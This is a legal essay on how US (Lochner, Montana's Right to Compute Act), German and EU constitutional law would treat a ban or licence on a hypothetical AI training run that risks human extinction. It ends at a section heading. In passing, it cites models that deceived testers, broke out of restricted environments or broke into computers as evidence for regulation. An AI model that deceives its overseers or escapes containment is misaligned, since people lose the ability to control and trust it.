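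Another passage in *Lochner* could help the company more. Peckham cited with approval three state courts that had struck down licences for horseshoers, and he warned against regulating a trade because of "some small amount of unhealthiness". A company planning the 1 in 1,000,000 variant could say that its risk is small too. But horseshoers posed little danger to the public, and in 1889 the Court had unanimously upheld licences for doctors, who could do serious harm. Peckham was also discussing risks to workers who had agreed to do the job, and the people exposed to the variant have not agreed to its risk.

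The two standards would give different answers about a law more like the one for bakers, such as a limit of sixty hours a week for AI engineers because tired engineers make dangerous mistakes. Peckham rejected New York's similar argument that tired bakers are less clean, calling the connection "too shadowy and thin". Douglas would easily have upheld the limit on engineers' hours.

Many opponents of licensing worry instead that it would protect the largest companies. If the experts' assessment cost $20 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion run but 20% to that of a $100 million one. This is a good economic objection but unlikely to succeed in court. Even the Sixth Circuit asked only whether Tennessee's rule served some legitimate purpose besides protecting funeral directors, and preventing deaths is clearly such a purpose.

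*Craigmiles* is more useful as a guide to which licences deserve suspicion. Tennessee made newcomers train for two years, in some cases entirely under an established funeral director, for a job that didn't involve handling bodies. An AI licence would be similar if it required applicants to have worked at an already licensed laboratory, or if it let established companies skip the tests. Exempting small companies would be a poor remedy, because a training run with a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone is just as dangerous at a small company as at a large one. The government could pay for small companies' assessments instead.

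### Why companies plead free speech

Because business freedom has so little protection, companies look for a better-protected right. Minnesota banned AI "nudification", which produces realistic images of people's intimate parts not shown in the original picture, and set penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free-speech claims in the case. xAI argues that the law restricts speech based on its content and covers too much lawful expression.

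If xAI had relied on its freedom to run a business, Minnesota could have won by giving any plausible reason for the ban, and protecting people from fake sexual images is a very good one. But a law that restricts speech because of its content must usually pass strict scrutiny, the test xAI also wanted for California's disclosure law. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that Minnesota's ban isn't narrowly tailored, even though people have good reason to dislike nudification apps. That objection could decide the case under strict scrutiny but would be irrelevant under *Lee Optical*.

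The strategy hasn't worked so far. On 4 September, the day the Fifth Circuit ruled against Lucid, a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI has appealed to the Eighth Circuit. Kosseff (2026) explains in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the appeal may settle what an AI company must have known or intended before a state can hold it liable. Minnesota's law imposes strict liability, which judges accept for activities such as using dynamite but are much more reluctant to accept for speech.

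Some judges think this use of free speech revives *Lochner*. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of data about doctors' prescriptions for use in marketing drugs. Justice Stephen Breyer warned in dissent that judges who examine ordinary business regulation this closely would again be substituting their own views for the legislature's. The same concern applies to AI regulation, since nearly everything a language model does involves words.

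A company could argue that training a model is a kind of speech, because engineers express ideas in code and the finished model produces text. Even if a court agreed, it would probably uphold a ban on the example run. No government interest is more compelling than keeping everyone alive, and no narrower rule would remove the danger if the 1 in 100 chance remains after every precaution. The licence would be harder to defend under strict scrutiny, because it would delay many harmless runs. The government would have to show that a less restrictive measure, such as inspections during training, could not prevent the same disasters.

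## Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed on 16 April 2025, requires the state's courts to apply strict scrutiny to restrictions on computers, a much stricter test than the rational basis review that federal judges apply to business regulation. Its sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, had won protection for Bitcoin miners two years earlier, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). That protection, in Montana Code Annotated's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025), stops local governments from imposing rules on miners that they don't also impose on data centres. The 2025 Act is much broader, covering any tool that helps to compute, store or send information, from a phone to a frontier AI company's cluster.

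### What the statute contains

According to Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025), which open the Act, the state constitution's rights to property and free expression "also embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools. The property right comes from Article II, section 3, which also protects people's rights to defend their lives and to have a healthful environment. Under that section, everyone who enjoys these rights has corresponding responsibilities. The people endangered by the example training run could therefore cite the section too.

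The Act's main rule, in Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), requires government restrictions on owning or using computers for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". A clause in the middle of the rule describes these restrictions as infringing citizens' fundamental rights. The state could read that clause as a condition and argue that a company must prove an infringement before the test applies. But the Act's findings apply the same test to "any restrictions" without mentioning infringement, so the company probably wouldn't have to prove one.

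The rule binds the state, its counties and its cities, and Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) extends it to permits, tests and conditions as well as outright bans. It also protects use by an owner's "invitees", which plausibly includes a developer that rents chips from the owner. Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), the version Zolnikov introduced, also listed fees, but lawmakers deleted the word. A state that charged companies for the risks they impose, as supporters of apocalypse insurance propose, could argue that the charge was not a restriction, though a judge would be unlikely to accept that argument for a premium of $20 trillion.

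A compelling interest must be "of the highest order in protecting the public" and impossible to achieve by any milder measure. The Act gives four examples: making operators of AI-controlled infrastructure plan for risks, dealing with fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes, and preventing nuisances from physical data centres. None concerns a dangerous model, but the list is open-ended, and the bill's preamble acknowledges that industry leaders fear some uses of powerful computers "may pose a high risk to public health and safety". Zolnikov's original bill covered only interests in public health or safety. The final version covers any sufficiently important interest in protecting the public, which gives the government slightly more room to regulate.

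Lawmakers also weakened the duties for critical infrastructure. Under the original bill, anyone who used AI to control a power station, for example, had to be able to disable the AI and return the station to human control within a reasonable time. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) now requires only a reasonable risk-management policy, which the operator may write after deploying the system. Even this duty applies only if the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the Act doesn't define. The Act takes its list of critical facilities from a trespass law, Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), which includes refineries, dams and prisons but doesn't name data centres. A company could therefore carry out the example run without having to write a policy.

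Another clause provides that the Act does not preempt federal laws. No state statute could do so, and if Congress required a licence to train frontier models, a company in Montana would need one.

### Whether any law can make a purpose unlawful

The words "for lawful purposes" could make the right meaningless. If Montana banned training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, the state could argue that such training is now unlawful, so the Act doesn't protect it and no court need consider whether the ban is necessary. The same argument would work for any restriction, so the Act would protect nobody. Judges usually avoid interpretations that leave a statute without effect, so they would probably treat a purpose as lawful unless some law other than the disputed one forbids it.

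On this interpretation, the Act does not protect someone who uses a computer to commit fraud or murder, which are crimes whether or not a computer is involved. The words "for lawful purposes" then work much like Honoré's prohibition of harmful use.

The example run is less straightforward because the company's purpose is to build a useful model. Montana does have a general crime called criminal endangerment, which is knowingly creating a substantial risk of death or serious injury to another person. A 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone in the state probably qualifies. The company could reply that the Act refers to purposes, and that a man who drives dangerously to catch a flight has a lawful purpose. This is a fair point about the wording, but it is hard to believe that the legislators meant to protect his driving. Even if a court accepted the company's argument, the state could still try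 to justify stopping the run under strict scrutiny.

In the 1 in 1,000,000 variant, the risk may be too small to count as substantial, so the state would probably have to justify a ban under strict scrutiny.

### Later statutes and private lawsuits

The Act applies to any "law", including the Montana legislature's own statutes, but an ordinary statute can't bind future legislatures. If the next legislature required a licence for large training runs, and a court could not reconcile that requirement with the Act, the newer and more specific law would normally prevail. The legislature could remove any doubt by stating that the requirement applies notwithstanding the Right to Compute Act. The Act is therefore a much stronger limit on cities, counties and agencies, which can't repeal it.

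The act's findings look like an attempt to bind future legislatures, since they would have to respect a right that was already in the constitution. But judges decide what the constitution means, and Montana's don't treat every activity connected with Article II, section 3 as a fundamental right. In 2012 the state's supreme court refused to apply strict scrutiny to limits on selling medical marijuana, although the challengers relied partly on rights in that section.

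The Act restricts only government. A landlord may still forbid a tenant from installing servers, and a cloud provider may refuse to host the example run. The Act also preserves copyright, so a novelist can still sue a company that trained a model on her book without permission.

Nuisance suits are harder to classify, because a judge who orders a company to stop is part of the state. In *New York Times v Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional protection of speech limits private libel suits, because courts enforce state law when they decide them. A company could argue by analogy that an order against its training run is a government restriction. But the Act defines government actions as things a government entity has "enacted", which is an odd word for a judge's order in a private dispute. In the neighbours variant, the Act probably wouldn't prevent the five neighbours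 from asking for such an order, though they would still face the usual difficulty of suing before any harm has occurred. Awarding damages after an accident doesn't restrict the use of a computer, so it is even less likely to conflict with the Act.

### The example run under strict scrutiny

Suppose Montana bans any training run with at least a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone, and a company challenges the ban under the Act. Keeping people alive is an interest of the highest order if anything is. The ban is narrow because the company may still use the same machines for anything safer. If no milder measure would remove the danger, the ban is also necessary, and the state should win.

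The company could reply that it can move its cluster to Wyoming, where the run would be just as dangerous to people in Montana. A ban that only changes where the danger comes from might not seem "demonstrably necessary" to anyone's safety. This argument would be much weaker against a federal ban, and it fails in the neighbours variant, where moving the cluster would protect the neighbours. It isn't very good in the original case either, because moving a cluster takes time, other states may pass similar laws, and a state needn't allow something terrible on its own territory just because a neighbouring state might allow it.

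The result for the 1 in 1,000,000 variant depends on how the court describes the state's interest. If the interest is in eliminating every chance of human extinction, only a complete ban would achieve it. If it is in keeping the total risk very low, Montana could allow ten such runs a year, with a combined risk of about 1 in 100,000, and a court would strike down the complete ban as stricter than necessary. The company could also argue that Montana tolerates many other small risks of death, which might make its interest in eliminating this one seem less than compelling. The state would answer that ordinary accidents, unlike extinction, leave survivors. I think the company would have a real chance of winning, whereas under rational basis review it would have almost none.

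### What the state would have to prove

Nobody knows the odds that a real training run would cause human extinction, and the Act puts the burden of proof on the government. Suppose three equally respected experts estimate the chance at 1 in 20, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The average is about 1 in 60, and nearly all of it comes from the most worried expert. That average sounds like a good reason to stop the run, but the company would say that the experts' disagreement shows how little the state has demonstrated.

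The US Supreme Court has varied in how much proof of harm it requires from the government. In *Brown v Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. California's studies showed only a correlation between the games and aggression, and the Court held that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". A year earlier, in *Holder v Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court had upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods. It accepted the government's informed judgement that such help was dangerous and did not demand hard proof. Montana's courts could follow either approach, because the Act does not define "demonstrably".

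To be safe, the state would need evidence about the particular training run. The most useful evidence would be tests of earlier models trained by similar methods, especially if those models had deceived their testers or broken out of a restricted environment. Experts would have to explain how such behavior in a larger model could lead to people being killed. The state would also need to show why milder measures, such as keeping the model off the internet or inspecting it halfway through training, wouldn't be enough.

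Much of this evidence belongs to the company. A rule requiring the company to test the model and report the results would itself be a restriction under the Act, so the state might have to prove a danger exists before it could demand the information needed to prove it. A court could avoid this problem by accepting weaker evidence for a reporting rule, which burdens a company far less than a ban does. I think it should, but a lawsuit over the rule could easily last longer than the training run.

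### The spread of the idea

ALEC's model bill is nearly identical to Montana's Act and was probably based on it. One of the model's examples of a compelling interest is requiring infrastructure operators to write a risk-management policy, wording that Montana's lawmakers added while amending their bill. But the model leaves out the section of Montana's Act that requires operators to write the policy.

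In New Hampshire, three Republicans proposed a constitutional amendment that would have bound future legislatures as well as local officials. It declared that the right of individuals to use computing resources "shall not be infringed", with no exception even for compelling interests. A House committee voted 17 to 0 against it on 12 November 2025, according to NH Cornerstone's *CACR6*, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* records that the House killed it by voice vote on 7 January 2026. The ordinary bill that Hedger and Morabito supported won a 15 to 0 committee vote, according to FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute*, and passed the House on 11 March. The Senate voted on the bill on 14 May, and Citizens Count lists its final status as interim study, which means that the bill did not pass but legislators may examine the idea further.

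Ohio's bill was introduced in July 2025 and left committee with amendments on 10 June 2026. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* lists no vote by the full House. Supporters who testified included the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and Americans for Prosperity. The only listed opponent was from the Alliance for the Great Lakes.

Arizona enacted a much narrower law in April 2025 that stops local governments from restricting what individuals do with computing power at home.

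In most states, politicians have been turning against data centres. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that only about 11% of recent data centre bills offered new or larger incentives to build them, down from about 32% in an earlier count.

Montana's Act reached court on 4 November 2026, when a local company, CubCloud AI, sued the city of Missoula. The previous month, the city council had broadened its definition of a data centre to close what its staff called a "loophole", as Weiss (2026) reports in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*. The old rules allowed data centres that took up less than half of a building, and CubCloud's computers filled about 20% of its building, according to MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026). The new definition depends on what the equipment does, and it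 prevents the company from expanding.

Dave Roland of the Goldwater Institute, which represents CubCloud, argues that such "blanket restrictions" are not narrowly aimed at noise, light or pollution (Fairbanks (2026), in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). This is a strong argument if the city is worried about noise, because Missoula could limit noise directly. It is weaker if the concern is data centres' total electricity use, though a court might not consider that an interest of the highest order. The case concerns where computers may go, so it won't settle whether Montana may forbid a dangerous model. It could show how much evidence a court expects from a government that says a restriction is necessary. The city's attorney has said the city will defend the ordinance, but it had not responded to the suit when MATR reported on 10 November.

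### Who benefits from the right

Supporters want to set clear limits on regulators before other states' rules spread. Zolnikov told a reporter that most states were "going in the wrong direction because of fear-mongering". Frazier and Cotton (2026), on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, discuss the Act as a way to protect access to AI. CubCloud is a good example for them because it is a small company that followed the old rules and then found that the city had changed them. A large company could more easily have built elsewhere.

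County officials say the Act leaves the limits of their power unclear. When Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data centre at Broadview, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require two thirds of the county's voters to approve any such project. "We don't know what we have the power to do," Mark Morse, the county commission's chair, told Vanderby (*How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*, 2026). If officials can't predict what a court will allow, a developer that can afford a lawsuit may get what it wants without suing. Critics therefore have reason to see the Act as protecting data centres and the large firms that build them.

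The Act still allows governments to take action against nuisances from data centres. Missoula County, whose rules are separate from the city's, approved a pause of up to a year on new and expanding data centres (Fairbanks, in *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers*).

Montana's mining law is much clearer to officials than strict scrutiny, because anyone can check whether a city treats miners worse than data centres. Officials may learn what strict scrutiny requires only after years in court. Strict scrutiny also protects a student's laptop and a frontier AI company's cluster equally, although only the cluster could be used for the example run. A legislature that mainly wanted to protect ordinary people's access to computers could follow Arizona and protect what they do at home.

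## Germany's pharmacy and nuclear power judgments

Under German constitutional law, unlike under Montana's Act, the level of protection depends on what the property is for and how much a restriction limits someone's working life.

Two articles of the Basic Law, Germany's 1949 constitution, matter most here. Article 12 lets people choose their occupation freely but allows laws to regulate how they practise it. Article 14 guarantees property but lets laws define its content and limits. It adds, "Property entails obligations. Its use shall also serve the public good" (translation from the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*). Companies based in Germany can rely on both articles, so suppose the company planning the example training run is German.

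Those two sentences contradict premise 2 of the property argument, that owners may use what they own as they choose. But if read broadly enough, they would let a government forbid any use it thought pointless. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has had to decide which rights owners and workers keep.

### A second pharmacy in Traunreut

In 1956 a qualified pharmacist applied to open a pharmacy in Traunreut, a small Bavarian town that already had one. Under Bavaria's Pharmacies Act, a new pharmacy had to be in the public interest, to secure the supply of medicines. It also had to be financially sound without weakening neighbouring pharmacies so much that they could no longer do their job. The authorities turned him down because they thought one pharmacy was enough. He complained to the Federal Constitutional Court and won. The court's *Apotheken-decision* (1958) is usually called the Pharmacy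 judgment in English.

The judges reasoned that choosing an occupation is an act of self-determination, which the state should leave alone as far as possible, while practising one affects other people. They therefore distinguished three levels of restriction:

1. Rules about how people practise an occupation, such as a pharmacy's opening hours. Sensible considerations of the common good can justify these, unless they are excessively burdensome.
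2. Personal qualifications for entering an occupation, such as a pharmacist's training. These must protect an especially important public interest, and must not demand more than the proper performance of the work calls for.
3. Conditions that applicants can't influence, such as whether a town needs another pharmacy. In general, only severe dangers to a public interest of paramount importance can justify these, and the dangers must be provable or highly probable.

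A legislature must choose the mildest level of restriction that will work. It may move to a stricter one only if it can show that milder rules would very probably fail.

Bavaria feared that pharmacists with too few customers would sell drugs carelessly. The Court looked at Switzerland, where pharmacists could open shops freely, and saw no sign that public health had suffered. Bavaria could also address careless selling by regulating how drugs were sold. The judges suspected that entry conditions like Bavaria's served to protect existing businesses from competition, a purpose they thought could never justify keeping a qualified person out. Forty-six years later, an American appeals court accepted that same purpose as a justification for Oklahoma's coffin law.

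*Lochner Abroad* is a survey of German basic rights for American readers. The comparison in its title is fair in that German judges still examine business regulation closely, but the law that Joseph Lochner broke would probably have survived under the pharmacy judgment's three levels. A limit on bakers' hours only regulates how they work, and in 1968 the German court upheld a ban on baking at night.

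### The steps of proportionality

The three levels apply proportionality, the test that a limit on a right must be suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016*, on closing Germany's nuclear power plants, considers each requirement in turn. A law is suitable if it can help to achieve a legitimate aim, even if it can't achieve it completely. It is necessary if no milder measure would be equally effective. It is not excessive if the burden on the people affected is reasonable when weighed against what the public gains.

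A law that forbids companies to connect a model to the internet during training is suitable if it makes escapes less likely. It is necessary if no milder measure, such as a monitored connection, would prevent escapes just as well. A company could still win at the last step if the ban cost it billions and barely reduced the danger. American rational basis review, which the opticians faced in *Lee Optical*, has no such step.

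### The breeder reactor at Kalkar

In December 1972 German authorities gave the first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder is designed to produce more nuclear fuel, in the form of plutonium, than it uses. A farmer who owned land within a mile of the site sued. In *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1977), the regional appeals court, OVG Muenster, concluded that the Act was unconstitutional so far as it allowed reactors of this type. The judges thought parliament should have set more concrete rules for something so dangerous.

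In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), by contrast, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. The Court agreed that only parliament may decide whether the country uses nuclear energy, because the decision affects everyone's freedom and living conditions. But it held that parliament had already made that decision in the Act and could leave the details of safety to officials.

The Act required builders to take every precaution necessary "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The farmer's side could object that this was vague, but the judges thought fixed rules would go out of date and make reactors less safe. Their reasoning is a good argument against relying only on a threshold like the 10²⁶ calculations in California's SB 53, since a better training method might produce an equally dangerous model with fewer calculations. Under a standard like the Act's, however,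 a company can't know what the law will permit as exactly as Cyrus Alger could from the line in Boston harbour.

The Court also held that the acceptable probability of an accident falls as the possible harm grows. Parliament didn't have to require a probability of zero, because nobody can prove that a reactor will never fail. The state must guard against danger as far as practical reason can exclude it. The rest is residual risk, which all citizens have to bear as part of living in a technological society.

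The farmer lost, but the reactor never produced any electricity. According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project, the builders finished the reactor in 1985, but the state government had turned against nuclear power and wouldn't grant an operating licence. The project ended in 1991.

### Whether citizens must bear a risk of extinction

The example run's 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone is not a residual risk, though the company planning the run might call it one. Residual risk is what remains after the state has excluded every danger that practical reason can exclude, and not starting the run would exclude this danger.

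A German woman living in Zurich wanted her government to press for a limit on the energy of the Large Hadron Collider, which two men also sued over in Hawaii. She feared that it would produce a black hole and that the Earth might have less than five years left. In its *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2010), the Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up her complaint but explained how the reasoning in Kalkar applies. If a scientific project could cause a disaster of "apocalyptic" extent, that outcome must be practically impossible, judged by the state of science and technology. Where scientists discuss an intelligible way for it to happen, or experts can't fully rule one out, the state has to take suitable precautions and end any participation of its own in the project.

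On this reasoning, Germany would have to do something about the example run. The duty comes from the right to life in Article 2 of the Basic Law, which German judges read as requiring the state to protect people from one another as well as from officials. In the American cases about breweries and bakers, the courts only decided whether a government may restrict an owner, and the US Constitution generally doesn't require the government to protect people from private businesses.

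The case with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of disaster is harder to judge. Suppose Germany tolerates a reactor with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people, which is an expected 0.01 deaths. If the acceptable probability must fall in exact proportion to the harm, a training run that could kill 8 billion people would need a chance of disaster below about 1 in 800 billion. Nobody could show that about a real training run. But the Court has never adopted an exact formula, and a judge might think that 1 in 1,000,000 is close enough to practically impossible.

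There are reasons to be stricter about extinction than about reactors. The judges in 1978 relied on parliament's ability to learn. Parliament might have to reconsider if new dangers came to light, and Kalkar was only a prototype, built partly to help it decide in the 1990s whether to use breeders on a large scale. In the example, the prototype is a training run that could kill everyone, which would leave nobody to learn from it. It is also easier to ask citizens to bear a risk that their own parliament has accepted, but Germans are only about 1% of the people whom the run endangers.

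The woman in Zurich lost because she hadn't coherently explained the danger. Most physicists who had studied the question ruled it out, and even the minority said only that nobody had disproved their theory. The Court held that people must explain how a feared disaster could happen, however large it would be, because otherwise they could stop any research by inventing a frightening enough story. That is a sensible correction to Posner's formula for injunctions, which has no such requirement.

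A complaint about frontier AI would have a better chance than the collider complaint. The judges distinguished the collider from the nuclear cases because everyone agreed that reactors contain deadly radioactivity and disputed only whether engineers could control it. AI falls between the two. Models have broken into other people's computers, and some of the people who build them warn of extinction, but experts disagree about how likely such behavior is to lead to extinction. Even a well-supported complaint might achieve little, because the Court leaves the government to assess scientific disputes. It intervenes only if the state has done nothing, or if its measures are wholly unsuitable or fall far short. A citizen might therefore be able to force Germany to investigate a training run but not to ban it.

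### Gravel and groundwater

Whether a ban takes something from the company depends on what the company owned before the ban. German law has a clear answer from a 1981 dispute over a gravel pit.

A gravel business in north-west Germany had long dug below the water table on its site near a town's wells. A federal water law now required a permit, and the town refused one because the digging might pollute its drinking water. The owner asked for compensation, and Germany's highest civil court was inclined to agree because a landowner seems to own what lies under the surface, including the gravel.

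The Constitutional Court disagreed. It held that public laws such as the water law define ownership along with the civil code. Parliament had put groundwater under public control, so owning land did not include a right to dig into the water beneath it. The owner couldn't demand payment for losing a right that the law no longer gave him, particularly because the law had given existing businesses several years to adjust.

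This resembles the bundle theory of ownership. But Article 14 would protect nothing if parliament could define property however it liked, so the Federal Constitutional Court requires every redefinition to be proportionate, to treat owners equally and to respect expectations that the law has encouraged. The court protects property especially strongly where it secures someone's personal freedom, and gives parliament more room to limit it where it has a large effect on other people. A family's house, or the dog-grooming shop in Tomasi's example, is near the strongly protected end of this scale. A nuclear power plant is near the other end, and a frontier AI company's cluster surely is too.

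### Closing the nuclear power plants

In 2002 Germany decided to phase out nuclear power. Each plant received an allowance of electricity it could still generate, based on a working life of 32 years, and would close when it had used this up. Companies could transfer unused allowances to newer plants, and the plants had no fixed closing dates. In late 2010 a new government gave each plant enough extra allowance for about twelve more years. In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. By August the German parliament had cancelled the extra allowances and set a closing date for every plant. Eight of them immediately lost the right to generate electricity.

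The energy companies E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall complained that this was expropriation. Wehrmann (2016) reported in *Germany's constitutional court backs speedy nuclear exit* that they wanted large sums in compensation. The Court rejected the expropriation claim. In German law, an expropriation transfers property from its owner to the state or somebody else, and the owner must receive compensation. Here nobody had acquired anything from the companies, which still owned their land and buildings. Germany had only restricted what they could do there. The judges held that such a restriction isn't an expropriation even if it destroys almost all of the property's value. They added that a licence to run a dangerous plant isn't generally property, although the plant and its permitted use are.

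Owners have less protection on this point in Germany than in the United States, where, under *Lucas*, a total loss of land value is a taking in most cases. But even as a limit on property, the German law still had to be proportionate.

The companies pointed out that German experts had learned nothing new about their own reactors from Fukushima, and that parliament had judged the same risk acceptable a few months earlier. The Court replied that deciding whether to live with a high-risk technology is partly political. When an accident is extremely unlikely but could do enormous damage, parliament may respond to an event that only changes how people feel about a danger they already knew of. The Court also accepted that reactors just across the border would keep running, since closing the German ones still reduced the risk in Germany.

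This broad power may remind owners of Karen, the neighbour who wants to ban a rifle because it frightens her, but the Court did limit it. Serious restrictions need weighty reasons based on dangers that people can realistically recognise, and a change in public mood will often not be enough to justify suddenly destroying investments. Fear of a reactor meets that standard, and so would fear of the example run.

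### What the operators were still owed

The state owed the companies almost nothing for cancelling the extension, even though it was very large, at more than 1,800 terawatt-hours. Parliament had granted it for political reasons, the companies hadn't earned it, and they'd had too little time to base their plans on it.

The Court did, however, find it unreasonable that RWE and Vattenfall would lose part of their 2002 electricity allowances. The allowances were meant to compensate the companies for losing the right to run their plants without a time limit. They were also part of an agreement in which the government promised to leave the plants' remaining operation undisturbed, and one of RWE's allowances had settled a lawsuit over a plant that had already shut. The closing dates made it impossible for RWE and Vattenfall to use a total of 81,000 to 88,000 gigawatt-hours in their own plants, while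 their competitors E.ON and EnBW had capacity to spare. Respecting the promise would have delayed the exit very little, because the unusable amount was only about 3% of what the 2002 law had allotted to the whole industry.

It also found that Germany owed some compensation for money companies spent on the plants because of the extension, but only for spending between the parliamentary vote of 28 October 2010 and the government's announcement of a moratorium on 16 March 2011. Companies that invested before the vote did so at their own risk, and after the announcement they could expect the policy to change.

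Parliament had until 30 June 2018 to put this right and could choose how. It could let some plants run longer, make allowances easier to sell, or pay adequate compensation, which didn't have to cover the full loss. A law passed that summer was supposed to take effect once the European Commission approved it or gave a binding answer that no approval was necessary, but the Commission's staff sent only an informal letter. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a new complaint by Vattenfall in its *Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020). It held that the law had never come into force and that its compensation rules would have been inadequate anyway.

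The government settled with four energy companies in March 2021 for about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. In return, the companies dropped their lawsuits and an international arbitration in which Vattenfall wanted more than €4 billion. Germany's last three reactors closed in April 2023.

### A German licence for frontier training

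If the German parliament required a licence for training frontier models, EU law would also apply, including the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 of the EU Charter. But the Pharmacy judgment already gives us a fairly good way to separate the parts of such a law.

A duty to report test results only regulates how a company works, so sensible reasons would be enough to justify it. A rule that the people in charge must have training in AI safety sets a personal qualification, and would stand if the training was relevant and not excessive. A limit of three licensed companies would be like Bavaria's rule, because a fourth company couldn't get a license however careful it was.

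The state might still be able to justify limiting the number of runs, because rules for individual runs can't stop small risks from adding up. But reserving the permitted runs for established companies would be no safer than allocating them by lottery, so that part of the law should fail.

The main condition, that experts judge the run acceptably safe, is harder to classify. If a company can meet it by taking more care, the condition is like an exam that a student can pass by working harder. But if nobody knows how to make a large model safe, the condition is beyond every applicant's control, and the state would have to meet the most demanding standard. The company could also describe its occupation narrowly, as training frontier models, so that refusing the licence looks like excluding it from an occupation. The state would say that the occupation is developing AI, which the company can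 still do.

The standard requires the state to show that a severe danger is provable or "highly probable", but the disaster itself can be unlikely. A known 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone is a severe danger, so a company refused a licence for the example run would be wrong to object that such a chance is neither provable nor highly probable. If only a certain or probable disaster counted, Germany couldn't have required licences for reactors on safety grounds either.

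For a real run, the government couldn't prove any such figure. But when the state of Saxony-Anhalt challenged limits on genetically modified crops, the Federal Constitutional Court let parliament guard against long-term effects that science hadn't yet settled, without proof that the crops were harmful (*Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act*, 2010). AI companies would find it much harder to fight a restriction under that standard than under Montana's, which requires a restriction to be "demonstrably necessary".

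### Compensation for a ban

A ban on the example run would not be an expropriation, because the state would acquire nothing. The company would be entitled to compensation for expropriation if the government took over the cluster for its own research. The ban would also easily pass the proportionality test. The company could still use its machines for safer work. The Court also gives weight to whether owners are responsible for the reason behind a restriction, and here the company created the danger.

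An AI company would have a better claim to compensation if the state had encouraged it to invest. Suppose parliament votes in January to promote frontier training, and in June the government announces a ban. A company spends €100 million before the vote, €300 million between the vote and the announcement, and €50 million afterwards. Under the reasoning in the nuclear case, only the €300 million could qualify for compensation, and only the part of it that the ban had made worthless. The company might recover something even if the state objected that nobody can reasonably rely on permission to endanger everyone. Parliament knew that reactors were dangerous when it extended their lives, and the Court still let operators rely on the extension, although lawyers were already disputing whether it was constitutional. Compensation seems fair when a government changes its mind after inviting people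 to invest.

Article 14 gives owners more than American takings law does in one way, because it protects the continued use of property ahead of its value. An owner who faces an excessive restriction must ask a court to remove it, rather than accept it and claim compensation. A German company could therefore try to have a two-year pause on all frontier training struck down. The government would have to explain why it couldn't exempt runs that companies had shown to be safe, and the Court prefers exemptions and transition periods to compensation. If officials couldn't tell safe runs from dangerous ones, the pause would probably stand.

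## Article 16 of the EU Charter and the AI Act

Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which became legally binding in 2009, recognises "the freedom to conduct a business". Germany's Basic Law protects occupations and property but has no separate article on running a business. In most human-rights documents this freedom is only a "silent subform of the right to property", according to Eurac Research's *The 16th of all EU-r rights*. A company planning the example training run might therefore expect more help from the Charter than from the German or American constitution.

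### A right with its limits written in

The rest of Article 16 is less promising for the company. The full sentence, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 16*, recognises the freedom to conduct a business "in accordance with Union law and national laws ...". Taken literally, this phrase would make the right worthless, because a government could defend any restriction by pointing out that it is a law. The Charter's article on free speech contains no such phrase, but Montana's protection of computing "for lawful purposes" has the same problem.

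The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats Article 16's wording as a reason to give legislators more room than they have with most other rights, but it still asks them to justify what they do. The Charter's official explanations trace the right to the Court's earlier decisions, beginning in 1974, on the freedom to carry on an economic activity and the freedom of contract.

Article 17 protects the right to own, use, sell and bequeath lawfully acquired property. The state may deprive people of it only in the public interest, under a law, and with fair compensation paid in good time. But the law may regulate the use of property as far as the general interest requires. This is close to the opposite of premise 2 of the property argument, that owners may use what they own as they choose. As in Germany, an order not to start the example run would only restrict the cluster's use, so the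 duty to compensate for a deprivation wouldn't apply.

Article 52(1) sets the conditions for limiting any Charter right. A law must provide for the limit, and the limit must leave the "essence" of the right intact. It must also be proportionate and genuinely serve a general interest that the EU recognises or protect the rights of others. The proportionality test is much like Germany's. The essence requirement is stricter, because no public benefit can justify a measure that destroys the core of a right.

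### Football clips, file sharing, pay rises and a cement works

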